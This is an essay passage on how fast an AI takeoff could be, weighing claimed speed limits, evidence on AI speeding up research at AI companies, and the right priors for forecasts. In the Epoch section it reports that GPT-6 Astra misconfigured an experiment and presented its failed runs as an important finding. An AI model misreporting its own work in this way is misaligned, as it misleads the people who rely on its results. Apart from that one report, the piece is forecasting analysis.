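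### Were these speed limits?

The survey organisers asked forecasters when AI would reach a milestone or what score it would get, not what the fastest possible progress would be. Nearly all the errors are therefore in central forecasts, including the 2054 date with its overrun of 17.

The forecasts do well on the first test because they have dates and numbers, but some of the most striking quotations fail it. In 2023, for example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was recalling his earlier view when he said he had felt that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. On the second test the results are mixed. A median from a thousand researchers shows what a typical expert believed, but individual answers varied widely, and some well-known people publicly expected much faster progress.

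Forecasters come closest to claiming a limit when they give an outcome a low probability, though, like Fermi when he gave a chain reaction 10%, they aren't saying it is impossible. The superforecasters who gave 2.3% to an Olympiad gold by 2025 nearly ruled it out, as did the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest who thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Measured against that 20%, the overrun on MATH falls from a factor of 7 to 3.3 in percentage points, and to 2.2 in log-odds.

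A few experts have given a minimum time. The statistician Nate Silver said in 2025 that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems matched superforecasters on its own test in 2026. By that measure, Silver's minimum was at least ten times too long. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on Metaculus were still ahead of every individual AI system in the spring of 2026, so whether Silver's minimum has already been proven wrong depends on which comparison we use.

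## Which speed limits are claimed for AI takeoff, and what is the evidence?

People who expect a slow AI takeoff name specific limits, such as ideas getting harder to find, too few chips for experiments, or customers being slow to change, whereas most forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics were giving a best guess. Whether these limits hold depends largely on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released evidence about that loop, and the evidence is mixed.

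### A loop that can speed up or slow down

Companies make AI more capable by using more computing power and by improving the software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods. Software efficiency doubles when a new method produces an equally good model with half the computing power. People still direct the research behind these improvements, although AI writes much of the code. If AI could do all of this research, a doubling in efficiency would let a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, and they could look for the next doubling.

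But the next doubling is usually harder to find. Suppose each one requires the company to multiply its cumulative research effort (all the research it has ever done) by a factor *m*. Each doubling then takes *m* times as much new work as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes *m*/2 times as long. Without any new chips, progress accelerates if *m* is less than 2 and slows down if *m* is more than 2.

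Say the first doubling takes six months. When *m* is 1.6, the second takes 4.8 months and the third 3.8, and ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 27 months. When *m* is 2.5, the second takes 7.5 months and the third 9.4, and ten doublings take almost 17 years. (In the first case the formula also fits infinitely many doublings into 30 months, so something else must eventually stop the process.)

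Researchers usually express this as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. The two examples have *r* values of about 1.5 and 0.76, and the threshold is 1. Progress could be fast even below the threshold, because replacing a few thousand human researchers with far more AIs would cause one big jump in speed before progress slowed. Davidson (2026) stresses in *Updates from METR report* that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress did not then keep accelerating.

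### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that AI is unlikely to improve itself at an accelerating rate, partly because good ideas become harder to find. The best evidence that ideas become harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that the chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

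These are solid estimates, but they don't show that *m* is above 2. The 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings, and over the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. That is almost five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold, even though ideas kept getting harder to find. The comparison is rough because it uses yearly instead of cumulative effort. For the whole economy, Bloom and his colleagues' estimates imply only about a third of a doubling of output for each doubling of effort. So the evidence could support either side, depending on whether AI software behaves more like chips or more like an entire economy.

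Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, chess programs' ratings rose fairly steadily while their computing power grew exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Whether returns look strong or weak therefore depends partly on the scale, as it does in forecasts of benchmark scores.

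### Chips, experiments and the slowest task

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run their tests. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that when a product needs several tasks that cannot replace one another, the slowest-improving tasks eventually limit overall progress, however fast the others improve.

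Economists often describe such a bottleneck with this formula:

*F* = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *F* is the effective research effort, *C* the computing power available for experiments, *L* the work done by human and AI researchers, and ρ a measure of how easily one can replace the other. Set *C* and *L* to 1 today, then raise *L* while *C* stays the same:

| Value of ρ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
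|---|---|---|---|
| Very close to 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the lower two rows, the number of chips sets a speed limit that more intelligence cannot raise. The same reasoning applies to a single researcher's day. Kwa, who works at METR, considers a case where coding once took half of the working time and the remaining work is a strict bottleneck. Even if coding became instant and researchers spent all the saved time on the remaining work, total output could only double.

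Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out in 2025 with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour could easily replace computing power in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to improve the best models.

Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought and generally expects a fast takeoff, thinks the supply of chips could plausibly limit progress to several times today's pace. He also considers that many new algorithms may only work, or only be discoverable, at larger scales of training. If so, even very clever researchers could not make much progress with a fixed supply of chips.

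Training also takes time. gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). If every improvement required a new run, a company could produce at most three or four generations of AI a year. But companies can also improve a model they have already trained, and more efficient algorithms would let them shorten the runs.

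### Slow customers and the lack of precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main speed limits lie outside the laboratory. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and then people and organisations change how they work, which takes longest. The evidence is mostly historical, such as the slow payoff from electricity in factories. The modest share of employees who use AI at work every day also fits this pattern.

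However, an AI company that uses its own models for research does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt them. Slow adoption could therefore delay takeoff as Christiano measures it, by economic growth, but hardly affect takeoff measured by what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI can acquire some kinds of knowledge only slowly is a better objection to a fast takeoff in the laboratory. For example, finding out whether a drug causes harm after five years takes five years, unless there is a very good substitute for waiting.

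The broadest argument is that no economy has ever grown as fast as a takeoff would require. World output has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it every 23 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines whether AI could raise growth about tenfold. At 30% a year, output would double every 2.6 years, and no large economy has ever sustained that rate.

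Erdil and Besiroglu set out the objections but don't think most of them are decisive. They compare the possible acceleration to the Industrial Revolution, which also raised growth about tenfold, although over a much longer time. Their main argument is that the size of the workforce limits growth in a modern economy, because companies can reinvest profits in machines but not in people. If AI could do the work of people, companies could reinvest in workers as well. Doubling the machines and the workers would double output, and the additional research would increase it further, so each round of growth would be faster than the last.

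"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it. The paper leaves open how strictly governments would regulate AI and whether physical bottlenecks would slow production. The lack of precedent for such growth is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because no company has ever been able to manufacture a workforce. This is a reason to doubt that the old growth rate is a limit, but it gives little indication of what the new rate would be.

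### The numbers behind a fast takeoff

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated the speed of takeoff as the time AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years, with a 25% chance that it would take less than one year. His model included growing investment in chips as well as better software.

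In 2025 he and Tom Houlden modelled software progress with the number of chips held fixed. They assumed that fully automating AI research would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. For *r* they used 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that AI would then make more than three years of progress, at the earlier rate, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

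These results depend on *r*, which nobody has measured well. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the previous one, a mild acceleration. At the bottom of the estimated range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long, and at the top, 0.6 times. The median is so close to the threshold that a fairly small error would turn acceleration into a slowdown. Estimates for particular kinds of software, such as chess programs and image recognition, fall on both sides of the threshold. The model's fast result relies heavily on the initial jump, which would happen whatever the value of *r*.

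### Will it be smooth?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether a fast takeoff would come gradually or suddenly. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will build one that is a bit worse, and companies will compete to use it. The effects would be visible for years before the most dramatic changes. He expects change to be fast but to accelerate fairly smoothly.

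Yudkowsky expects AI to cross thresholds, as a nuclear reactor does. Almost nothing happens in a reactor while each split atom causes, on average, slightly less than one other to split, but the reaction grows exponentially once that number rises slightly above one. He also points out that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. Christiano replies that the jump from apes to people is a poor guide because evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies are trying to make every version of AI useful.

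Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they disagreed, and settled on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given that outcome about twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had found their views equally plausible should have come to favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. The bet tested how fast AI would get good at mathematics more than it tested whether progress comes in jumps.

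### Is Anthropic's AI speeding up Anthropic?

The most detailed evidence on the feedback loop comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until late October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that the company's models have been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

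Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI cannot yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training.

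That last finding fits Christiano's view, because AI seems to be speeding up research well before it can replace researchers. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's view, because the threshold he expects could still lie ahead.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger increase in effective research labour. Part of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which did not speed up. If software normally accounts for half to two thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the top row of the table, labour has to increase by the square of that number, or four- to ninefold. She raises her estimate to about tenfold because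 the rate at which ideas get harder to find also rose during the months of fast progress.

Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which agrees surprisingly well with Cotra's figure, but her figure already assumes an answer to the dispute about bottlenecks. With a ρ of −0.4, a threefold increase in research effort would take about 22 times the labour, and with a ρ of −1 no amount of labour would be enough. Davidson likewise concludes that the report is evidence against the most extreme bottleneck views but does not test his more moderate one.

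### A rival explanation

METR's conclusion about the role of AI is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks is also missing, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that nothing it saw would prevent further acceleration.

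The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation for the faster improvement of Anthropic's models. Perhaps Anthropic was only late to benefit from training reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that acceleration to AI doing research, since AI was not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor a year later.

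Two other findings make this more plausible. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers could also mean, as METR itself notes, that Anthropic's earlier scores were unusually low. But METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and it already allows for other causes in late 2025. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after its own jump, whereas if AI is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

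Davidson argues that even the sceptical explanation should make people expect a somewhat faster takeoff. He divides the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If AI did not provide much more labour, the same effort must have produced more progress than he had expected, unless Anthropic also sped up its hiring or gave its researchers many more chips for experiments. He changed his view a lot on the first step and a little on the other two. He thinks takeoff "could still go either way".

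Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues changed their minds more. They calculate that METR's figures imply that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. One of their simplest methods assumes that improvement continues at its recent rate, and gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. All their methods rely on data from one company over about a year, and several rely on that company's own reports.

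Anthropic crosses its own threshold for this kind of acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

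### OpenAI's falling loss

On 22 November OpenAI published a different measure, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and a lower loss means it predicts unseen text better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

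The sevenfold figure overstates how much AI progress as a whole has sped up, because the loss doesn't capture gains from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss even though o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that comes after pretraining (Lorica, 2026). The loss therefore missed much of the progress between 2022 and 2025, which makes the earlier period look slower than it was.

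There are also doubts about the curve itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits it had little test text that its models had not already seen. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces.

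If the break is real, it may have a cause other than AI doing research. gw wants others to first rule out the explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break in similar terms. Any company that clears such a backlog would improve very fast for a while, and a straight line through those months would be a poor guide to the following years. The data so far cover less than a year after the break, so they can't distinguish a backlog from a lasting acceleration.

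OpenAI released these numbers to support the other kind of speed limit, a rule. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies agree on levels of loss that no company will pass until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures but thinks a limit on loss alone would have drawbacks, because companies could get around it by doing more reinforcement learning, or use the waiting time to find better training methods. A forecast of takeoff speed therefore also depends on whether such rules come into force.

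### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in the safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), although AI already wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

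A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could contribute a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find. But the October report deserves more weight because it is a measurement, while Kavukcuoglu was making a remark in an interview. The report also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without measurably speeding up its progress, as the slowest-task argument predicts.

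### Epoch's test of real work

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Its employees graded the results by the standard they expect of each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that an employee who handed in work like that would have to redo it.

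The failures often came from poor judgement. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models' abilities. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at planning worthwhile experiments. If judgement and experiment planning improve slowly, they are the skills most likely to hold back automated research.

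In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on the capability index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

AI failed every task partly because of how Epoch chose them. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always show AI failing at the rest. The scores are therefore more informative than the pass rate, but a score of 82% doesn't mean that AI is 82% of the way to replacing the staff, since the missing requirements may be the hardest. In February 2026 an Epoch researcher,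 Anson Ho, had tried to automate his own job. AI failed at all of his tasks, but he expected it to manage them by the end of the decade.

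## How far should these cases change a prior about AI takeoff?

The evidence from AI companies doesn't settle how fast takeoff would be, so any forecast still depends heavily on the prior. The experts' past mistakes could justify a prior that gives a fast takeoff more probability than the speed limits people claim for AI would allow. Most of those limits have no basis in physics, and limits of that kind have often been wrong.

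### Do the premises hold?

The doubtful word in the claim about past limits is "often". Okun's range and many floor costs for solar systems failed, but nobody has counted the limits that held, and people remember failures better. The argument needs only a modest failure rate, though. If a limit rules out a fast takeoff completely, then

P(fast) = P(limit fails) × P(fast if the limit fails)

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the limit doesn't hold, and a 10% chance of a fast takeoff if it doesn't, should put the chance of a fast takeoff at 2%. To get below 0.1%, the same person would have to be more than 99% sure that the limit holds. It is rarely reasonable to be that sure of a number estimated from past data.

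The formula also shows why a broken limit doesn't make the fastest scenario likely. A broken limit shows that the experts' range was too narrow, but not how far outside it the truth lies. The cost of solar power fell by 15% a year, far faster than any projection, but still much more slowly than the cost of sequencing, which fell by 44% a year. The second factor in the formula therefore has to come from other evidence.

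The claim about AI is only partly true. Estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find come from past data, as Okun's ratio did, and so do the arguments from slow customers and from the lack of precedent. But chip factories take years to build, and some knowledge takes time to acquire. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord points out that running a large company well takes experience of events that happen about once a decade, and AI copies can't gain that experience before the events happen, however many copies there are. He thinks a superintelligent AI might need six months to 20 years to become competent at senior jobs.

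A limit can also hold without any basis in physics. Carbon capture stayed expensive even though no known law required it to. Predicted limits failed most clearly when they contradicted a long trend, but in AI the trend depends on the measure. The prediction that AI will soon improve slowly contradicts years of benchmark results, while the whole economic record supports doubts that the world economy will grow by 30% a year. A report on explosive growth from Open Philanthropy argues that growth has sped up greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration.

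### Which past cases count?

Inflation, solar panels and DNA have little in common, so a critic could object that the conclusion depends on who chose the cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a simpler version of this problem in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he was working with a team on a school textbook in Israel, and he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. The estimates centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

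The team relied on its own plan and progress, a method Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view. The outside view starts from the results of similar past cases, called the reference class. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

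If automating AI research is a project like writing a textbook, the outside view favours a slow takeoff. Kahneman's team took four times as long as it expected to write one, and the companies that promised driverless cars were late too. The outside view favours a faster takeoff if AI progress is more like solar power, whose cost fell faster than experts forecast.

The economist Robin Hanson uses a reference class with far more abrupt changes. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) estimates that world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. In his preferred model, the industrial economy has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, although actual growth is slower because the change from farming is incomplete. The underlying growth rate therefore rose about 250-fold with farming and about 140-fold with industry. Another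 jump of that size would make the economy double every week or two.

This class is small and the data are poor. Another of Hanson's models fits almost as well as his preferred one, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. His preferred model implied that the next jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that these transitions are more speculative the further back they lie. One modeller of long-run growth, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubts that applying elaborate mathematics to such bad data gives more insight than an ordinary debate.

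Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether these comparisons are useful. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. Hanson replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that one could collect predictions of events that people had called unprecedented, and count how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky replied in the same exchange that if the right reference class isn't obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view.

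Yudkowsky later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he describes one opponent who groups AI takeoff with prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true, while Hanson groups it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky would choose the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, and conclude that people who expect things to continue as before will look far too cautious. He trusts the outside view only when the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and similar forces are at work in all of them. Predicting when a student will hand in homework meets this standard. Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument, and that he wanted people to examine how reliable each abstraction had been in the past, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and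 "self-improving".

The cases in which change outpaced experts' supposed speed limits meet half of Yudkowsky's standard. Inflation and solar panels differ from each other about as much as either differs from AI, but their causes were quite different. They are therefore better evidence for a wide range of possible errors than for a precise estimate.

Philosophers have found no general solution to the reference class problem, which is that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that this affects even people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single prediction. According to strategy+business' *Looking Outside*,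 the outside view is most valuable for unusual projects, but their reference class is also the hardest to choose.

### Widening a forecast

A worked example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an expert expects takeoff, by Davidson's definition, to last 20 years. The overrun is 20 years divided by the actual time, so a tenfold overrun means a takeoff of two years. Assume the expert is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the time, and that the overrun is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The 95th percentile of that logarithm then lies 1.645 standard deviations above its median.

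A confident expert might put a twofold overrun, or a takeoff of ten years, at the 95th percentile. On a log scale, the standard deviation is then ln 2 / 1.645 = 0.42. Since ln 10 is 2.30, a tenfold overrun is 5.5 standard deviations above the median, and the probability of an overrun at least that large is about two in a hundred million.

Now suppose the expert looks at the past cases, which include overruns by factors of 5.8 for solar costs and 5.5 for the cost of disinflation (Okun's estimate against Ball's measurement), and moves the 95th percentile to a sixfold overrun. The standard deviation becomes 1.09, so a tenfold overrun is only 2.1 standard deviations out and has a probability of 1.7%. Tripling the 95th percentile has made a two-year takeoff more than 700,000 times as likely.

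The shape of the distribution matters as well. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. In particle physics, about 2.4% of pairs of measurements disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, whereas a normal distribution would allow fewer than one in a million. Scientists can't include an error they haven't thought of. During the first five years of the LEP particle accelerator, nobody realised that currents leaking from railway lines were disturbing its magnetic field. Bailey found that the disagreements fit Student's *t* distribution with about two or three degrees of freedom, which gives much more probability to extreme errors. Here is the chance of a tenfold overrun with each shape, using three degrees of freedom for the fat tail:

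| Overrun at the 95th percentile | Normal tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000002% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 2.8% |

If forecast errors have a fat tail, even the confident expert should give a two-year takeoff about a 1 in 460 chance. But Bailey studied measurements, so applying his result to forecasts is an assumption. The fat tail also can't be right for the most extreme errors, because it makes the average overrun infinite.

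Using the 95th percentile also assumes that one forecast in twenty is too slow by a factor of six or more. Two cases that are famous because the forecasts failed can't establish that rate. With a normal tail, the chance of a tenfold overrun is 5% if one forecast in ten is too slow by a factor of six or more, and 0.14% if one in a hundred is. If we allow for selection bias by supposing that only a fifth of forecasts have the wide error and the rest have the narrow one, the chance is a fifth of 1.7%, or 0.35%. Selection bias is therefore a good reason to lower the 1.7% estimate by a factor of five or ten, but not to return to two in a hundred million.

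Changing the reference class can have a larger effect. AI researchers expected a Millennium Prize problem to take about 17 times as long as it did. If an error that large is at the 95th percentile, there is a 9% chance that takeoff will be at least ten times as fast as people expect. If takeoff is instead like Kahneman's textbook and typically takes four times as long as people expect, that chance is about 0.04%, assuming the same spread as in the sixfold case. Hanson's class doesn't fit into this calculation because growth sped up more than a hundredfold at every transition in it, so someone who uses it has to estimate whether another transition is coming.

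A wider range also extends towards slower change. On the same assumptions, an expert who gives 5% to a takeoff of less than three years and four months must also give 5% to one of more than 120 years. Past errors justify moving the central estimate only if they mostly went in one direction. Energy modellers mostly underestimated how fast solar would grow, but company leaders who made predictions about AI and driverless cars mostly expected faster progress than occurred.

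### Several times faster, or hundreds of times?

If a forecast of a 20-year takeoff were too long by a factor of six, takeoff would last a little over three years, which is close to Davidson's median estimate. A hundredfold error would shorten it to ten weeks, and an error of about 7,000-fold would shorten it to one day, which Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff allows. No forecast of inflation or solar costs was wrong by close to a hundredfold. Climate scientists may have been wrong by a factor of 20 to 100 about Greenland, but their records could not have shown a faster change, whereas researchers can watch AI improve from month to month.

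If 5% of overruns are at least sixfold, the chance of an overrun of at least a hundredfold is about one in 85,000 with a normal tail and one in 220 with a fat tail. So the past cases make a takeoff of a few years more credible, but belief in a takeoff of weeks or days has to rest almost entirely on other arguments.

### Progress that feeds on itself

Solar panels and sequencing machines improved because people worked on them, whereas a fast takeoff depends on AI doing AI research. This difference makes the past cases a weaker guide, but it doesn't clearly favour a faster or a slower takeoff.

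Yudkowsky argues in *The Weak Inside View* that a trend becomes unreliable once its causes change. Moore's law depended on engineers who think at human speed. Yudkowsky didn't object to extending it from 2008 to 2015, but he refused to do so past the arrival of better-designed minds that run a million times faster than ours. He wrote that progress should then speed up, though he would not say by how much. A commenter replied that engineers already used computers to design chips, and that each generation of chips needed more machine help to keep the doubling time the same.

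Ord also expects a gradual process, in which AI takes over coding and simple experiments before anything harder. Even if an AI had every human research skill, progress might level off as the problems become more complex.

Solar power also had a feedback loop, in which falling prices increased installation and more installation lowered prices. Modellers imposed caps partly to stop this loop from running away in their calculations. The loop actually produced a fairly steady fall in cost, much faster than the models allowed but far short of the runaway change that the caps were meant to prevent.

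### When should specific evidence count for more?

Kahneman treats the outside view as an anchor that a forecaster should adjust. Someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York should guess the average height of women there, then raise the guess after learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team. Evidence about AI should adjust a prior about takeoff in the same way, but the same evidence will move a narrow prior less than a wide one.

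Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if takeoff will last two years or less as it is otherwise. It would raise the probability of such a takeoff from 1.7% to about 15% under a wide prior, but only from two in a hundred million to two in ten million under a narrow one. Reaching even odds takes evidence about 57 times as likely in the fast case under the wide prior and more than 40 million times as likely under the narrow one, and hardly any real evidence about AI is that strong. A forecaster whose range is too narrow will therefore keep dismissing evidence that should count.

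Yudkowsky would let a causal argument override a trend when the argument reaches a deeper cause and the evidence is lopsided. He had trouble thinking of a historical case in which the two had clashed, but DNA sequencing may be one. In 2007 laboratories were about to replace their Sanger machines, so anyone who knew about the new methods had good reason to distrust the old cost trend. They could have correctly expected costs to fall faster than the trend, but they could not have used the causal argument to predict a 900-fold fall in four years.

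For AI, the most useful evidence would be a reliable measurement of *r*, which determines whether automated research would keep accelerating. If several companies found *r* to be well below 1, that should count heavily against sustained acceleration, regardless of what happened with solar panels. A good estimate of how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips would be nearly as useful.

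METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast is weaker evidence, because a company catching up with its rivals could show the same pattern. Someone who thinks the finding is three times as likely before a two-year takeoff as before a slower one should raise their probability of a two-year takeoff from 1.7% to 5%. They should then lower it somewhat because Google DeepMind's index has been steady.

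### Preparing for both

Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of the one they find most likely. He is writing about when AI will transform the world, but the same reasoning applies to how long takeoff will last. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He writes that if a town's mayor learns the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, it would be irresponsible to carry on as if it won't. Waiting until the uncertainty is gone would leave only crude and hasty responses.

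How much effort a scenario deserves depends on its probability and on how much good preparation would do if that scenario happened, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls leverage. Suppose returns diminish so that effort is best split in proportion to probability times leverage. If a two-year takeoff has a probability of 1.7% and ten times the leverage of other scenarios, it should get about 15% of the effort. If its probability is 9%, it should get about half. If its probability is two in a hundred million, it should get almost none, even with a thousand times the leverage.

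A fast takeoff would leave little time to learn from mistakes. Ord warns that if five years of progress happened in one year, society could miss the smaller accidents that normally lead to regulation, and the first company to automate its research could gain an overwhelming lead. Governments would need rules and monitoring in place beforehand. A slow takeoff would leave time for treaties, new institutions and new fields of research, but many of these take years to produce results, so people have to start them before they know which kind of takeoff is coming.

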